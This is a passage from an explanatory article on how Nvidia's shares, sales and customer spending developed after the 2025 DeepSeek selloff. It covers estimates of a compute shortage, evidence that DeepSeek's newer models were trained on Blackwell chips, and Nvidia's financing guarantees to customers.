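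Profit also depends on Nvidia's prices and market share. Suppose customers buy 100 units of compute, and Nvidia sells 80 of them for $1 each. Each unit costs Nvidia 25 cents to make, so its profit is $60. The market then triples to 300 units, but competition cuts Nvidia's share from 80% to 50% and its price to 50 cents. Nvidia now sells 150 units, nearly twice as many as before, but its profit falls to $37.50.

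The numbers are invented, but Emanuel described this risk in January 2025. Cloud companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's business, and by late 2026 the chips they used in place of Nvidia's were becoming more common. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of that year. Jevons overlooked this kind of risk. He expected Britain's economy to suffer as its coal ran out, and didn't foresee how far oil and other fuels would replace it.

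Companies that sell other parts of an AI system can also take some of the money. To produce each token, a GPU must read the model's parameters and its record of the earlier text from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that, for a large open-weight model, moving this data generally takes longer than the arithmetic. Long answers from reasoning models therefore create demand for fast memory as well as GPUs, and Nvidia buys its memory from companies such as SK Hynix.

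Nvidia's best protection is a shortage of compute. If customers want more than all the chip makers can supply, Nvidia can keep its prices high, and a rival can sell every chip it makes without taking a sale from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, though it called its estimates highly uncertain. Greater efficiency eases a shortage because the same chips can produce more tokens. Unless demand grows enough to absorb the extra tokens, Nvidia loses some of its power to set prices.

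## What happened to Nvidia and AI spending after the selloff?

Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the day after the crash, rising 9% on 28 January 2025 to close at $128.99. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most American imports, they closed at $94.31, lower than on the day of the crash. They then climbed for well over a year. Reinicke's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* put their gain since the selloff at 58% in January 2026. They reached a high of $243.40 that October, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia shares fall more than 14% in a day* (2026), but had lost almost half their value by 20 November.

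| Date | Share price | Compared with the close on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025, before the crash | $142.62 | +20% |
| 27 January 2025 | $118.42 | |
| 28 January 2025 | $128.99 | +9% |
| 4 April 2025 | $94.31 | −20% |
| Late January 2026 | about $187 | +58% |
| October 2026 high | $243.40 | +106% |
| 20 November 2026 | $125.53 | +6% |
| 4 December 2026 | about $139 | +17% |

Someone who bought on the day of the crash could have doubled their money by October 2026, after first being down 20%. Someone who already owned the shares on the Friday before the crash was slightly worse off by 4 December 2026. Whether the selloff looks overdone therefore depends heavily on the end date, and the latest dates are unusually bad choices.

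### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) says Huang left amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, the day after Trump called for his return.

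Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week that ended on 20 November, and the company lost about $900 billion in market value. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, calls this the largest weekly loss of market value on record. The shares fell 14% on the Friday alone, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, notes that this was the steepest one-day fall since the DeepSeek crash.

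After Huang came back, Nvidia's shares recovered to close at $154.57 on 2 December (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average*, 2026). Two days later they fell 7.8% because Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing and admitted "material weaknesses" in its financial controls.

None of this news was about whether AI needs fewer chips, so it would be unfair to count the whole fall against the people who had dismissed the DeepSeek scare. The scandal explains only part of the fall. By 20 November the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, so the slide began more than a month before Huang resigned. The Nasdaq also fell more than 4.5% that day, and *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) connects that drop with doubts about whether the debt behind AI data centres will pay off. Morningstar's *Nvidia Shares Extend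 Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) attributes the roughly $2.4 trillion that Nvidia had lost since October to both the scandal and a wider selloff in AI shares, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Sales and spending

Nvidia's sales are a more direct test of the fears of January 2025. Its data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, three times as much, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Growth was also speeding up, since the latest figure was 110% higher than a year earlier.

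The latest figure comes from a press release, which the delayed filing would normally back up. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the auditor PwC's earlier approval of Nvidia's controls no longer holds. Weak controls could let an error through, but Nvidia says they caused none in the accounts it had already issued, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia shares fall as filing delay exposes financial control weaknesses* (2026).

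Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the quarter, or $10.80 at an annual rate. At $139, the shares cost about 13 times that profit, down from 56 times earnings in January 2025. The two multiples probably use different definitions of earnings, but that alone could not explain such a large gap. Profits had grown enormously, and investors were paying much less for each dollar of them.

One reason is Nvidia's own forecast. The company expected revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, with no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would be a 12% increase, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would rise only about 4%, compared with 20% the quarter before. Nvidia also expected its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) to fall from 74.8%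 to between 71% and 72%. Jeffrey Emanuel had warned in January 2025 that slower growth and a few lost points of margin would hurt the share price. The forecast includes both, though one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend.

Nvidia's customers did not cut their spending after DeepSeek. In February 2025, big technology companies planned to spend $335 billion that year, which seemed reassuringly large at the time. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, and Meta's from $39.2 billion to $72.2 billion, according to the companies' own results. In January 2026, Reinicke's article gave analysts' average forecast for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet as about $475 billion for the year. Later estimates were much higher. Super Data Science Podcast's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* says the five largest cloud companies are on track to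 spend $725 billion in 2026, though part of the difference comes from including a fifth company.

### Is there too little compute?

Sales and budgets show what customers bought, but customers could have bought more than they needed. Epoch AI tried to measure whether there was enough demand to use the chips. In May 2026, it estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. The estimate starts from a hypothetical case in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, run the open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

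A rack of 72 chips handles many requests together. It has to do arithmetic and it has to move data from memory, and since it can do both at once, a batch takes as long as the slower of the two. For B requests, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B

Reading the model's parameters from memory 1,000 times, once for each token of the answer, takes nearly all of the 869 milliseconds. Each read serves every request in the batch, so bigger batches are more efficient until B reaches about 869. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory reads, and adding requests no longer improves efficiency. Real chips fall short of their rated speeds, so the analysts adjusted their performance model to fit 111 test runs and estimated about 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. All the racks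 together could produce 20 billion tokens a second, but only 500 million if each prompt had 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions can easily reach.

The evidence on demand is much rougher. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, and an outside estimate showed similar growth for the whole industry. Epoch also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, together they would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

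On those numbers, the world had plenty of capacity for short requests at the end of 2025, and the predicted shortage depends on demand growing faster than supply. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year. If demand starts at 4 billion tokens and supply at 20 billion, demand catches up in about a year and a half. If demand starts at 200 million, it takes more than four years. For the longest prompts, the higher estimate of demand was already eight times what the chips could produce. Epoch published the piece as its authors' views and not necessarily its own.

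There were signs of a shortage by then. Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at busy times. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand its capacity, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. These signs are evidence against the glut that investors feared in January 2025, but they are weaker evidence about the years ahead, when the data centres now under construction will open.

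### The chips behind DeepSeek's newer models

In January 2025, DeepSeek's reliance on older Nvidia chips made the newest ones look overpriced, but DeepSeek seems to have since moved to a newer generation. Will DePue presented the evidence in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers. The numbers depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on details of the chip, such as its number of processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of them in the published parameters. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that would reproduce those traces. In a search of that size, luck alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations. For the six models he linked to Blackwell, Nvidia's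 recent generation of chips, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

DeepSeek's V3 model matches Nvidia's older Hopper chips, as DeepSeek had said, and its two V4 models from April 2026 match Blackwell chips. The method identifies only the chips that generated the numbers a model started from. The same chips were probably used for training too, but DePue acknowledges he hasn't proved this, and he can't tell where the chips were or whether anyone broke American export rules.

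He estimates that training the larger V4 model took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, though it could have taken anywhere from 750 to 6,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, so it appears to have used about as many chips as before, but much more powerful ones. Dario Amodei had expected developers to use their savings this way. At DePue's price of $70,000 each, 2,500 GPUs would cost $175 million, less than 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter. The estimate helps show what an efficient developer wants, but it is almost no evidence of total demand.

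DeepSeek has also made it easier to do without Nvidia. When it released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it published important routines in TileLang, a programming language that can work with several makers' chips, and Huawei had software ready the same day to run the model on its Ascend processors. This doesn't contradict DePue's evidence, because a company can train a model on one maker's chips and run it on another's. But inference is the business Nvidia pointed to when its shares crashed, and Huawei could take that business in China even if DeepSeek never trains on Huawei's chips. Training without Nvidia also seems possible. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on custom AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it.

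### Kimi K3

The fear of cheap Chinese models returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and chip shares fell amid other bad news. K3 turned out to be another model that matches Blackwell, with a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs. Investors got over their worry faster than in 2025, and Nvidia's shares reached their October high about three months after K3's release.

Nvidia's revenue grew 20% in the first full quarter after the release, but customers had probably ordered most of those chips before they heard of K3, so the growth is weak evidence of K3's effect on demand. Nvidia's supply commitments are more telling. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between the end of July and the end of October, with Huang still in charge. He evidently did not think K3 would leave him with unsold chips. If he was wrong, Nvidia will have to pay for many parts it doesn't need.

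### Borrowed money

Sceptics accept that spending has soared but doubt that the buyers can afford it. Reinicke reported that by January 2026, investors were already wary of deals in which AI companies seemed to pass money round in a circle. They especially doubted that OpenAI could pay for the more than $1 trillion of infrastructure it had committed to building.

Nvidia helps finance purchases of its own GPUs by guaranteeing its customers' obligations. *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker* (Parekh, 2026) cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that these guarantees had a gross value of $530 billion by the end of July, up from $184 billion a quarter earlier. Nvidia sells GPUs at full price to a small cloud company, then promises to make up the company's revenue if customers don't come, or to cover its rent. The promise lets the company borrow as cheaply as a much safer one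 and buy more GPUs than its own credit would allow. Nvidia records the sale immediately but carries the risk for years. The $530 billion is the full amount guaranteed, and Nvidia presumably expects to lose far less.

Nvidia's results suggest that its support for some customers matters. Sales to the largest cloud companies rose by about 70% over the year to $60.1 billion. Sales to everyone else, including small cloud companies and industrial and other business customers, rose 195% to $47.5 billion. More than half of the growth in data-centre revenue therefore came from the group that includes the customers Nvidia supports, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of that growth depended on the support.

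In *The NVIDIA Bubble*, Ed Zitron (2026) also criticizes where Nvidia's chips went. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that about $12 billion in restricted chips reached Chinese companies through a network around Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer. He also cites a claim by Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, that at least 20% of Nvidia's sales in its 2026 financial year came through China. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had acted unlawfully, but asked Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls.

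Even if the allegations are true, they are a strange argument for a bubble, because companies that go to such lengths to get GPUs presumably want them badly. The risk is to Nvidia's shareholders, since the company could suddenly lose those sales if the authorities closed the route. Zitron was also overconfident about Huang, declaring him "not coming back" six days before the board reinstated him. He sells subscriptions to a newsletter about the AI bubble.

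The best reply to the sceptics is that there was a shortage. In a typical bubble, builders put up more than anyone wants to use, but in the spring of 2026 AI companies were limiting how much their customers could use. Parekh worries about Nvidia's guarantees but thought the deals it had already signed looked safe. He expected Kress to be more careful with new ones, since she had resisted a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI that Nvidia then cut in half. Huang's return makes that restraint less certain.

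But a busy data centre can still lose money. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Benedict Evans thinks AI developers are heading towards selling a commodity at low margins. If so, they could keep every chip busy and still struggle to pay for the next generation, and lenders would notice before the chips fell idle.

### Did efficiency cause the spending?

Even if the demand is sound, cheaper AI may not have created it. To find out, one would have to know what companies would have spent if AI had not become more efficient. The 2026 figure of $725 billion doesn't show whether efficiency raised or lowered spending. Efficiency raised it if companies would otherwise have spent $500 billion, but lowered it if they would have spent $900 billion because every model needed more chips.

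Comparing the years before and after DeepSeek doesn't help much, because efficiency was already improving quickly before V3 and kept improving afterwards, and other things changed at the same time. Evans attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand from essentially one use, software development, in a market that had been short of capacity since 2022. Programmers probably came because the models had become good enough to be worth using, as Kim would expect. Yet an agent that works for an hour uses a huge number of tokens, and fewer people would let it do so at 2024 prices. Efficient training also helped make the models good. Even a detailed history of the period might not separate the effects of capability and cost.

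High demand for compute may lead to efficiency gains as well as result from them. Epoch expects a shortage of compute to push AI companies to look harder for efficient methods.

Better evidence would come from cases where a model's price fell, its quality stayed the same, and customers had enough time to change how they work. Demirer and colleagues' comparison of sellers offering identical models comes closest, but it covers only the short run.
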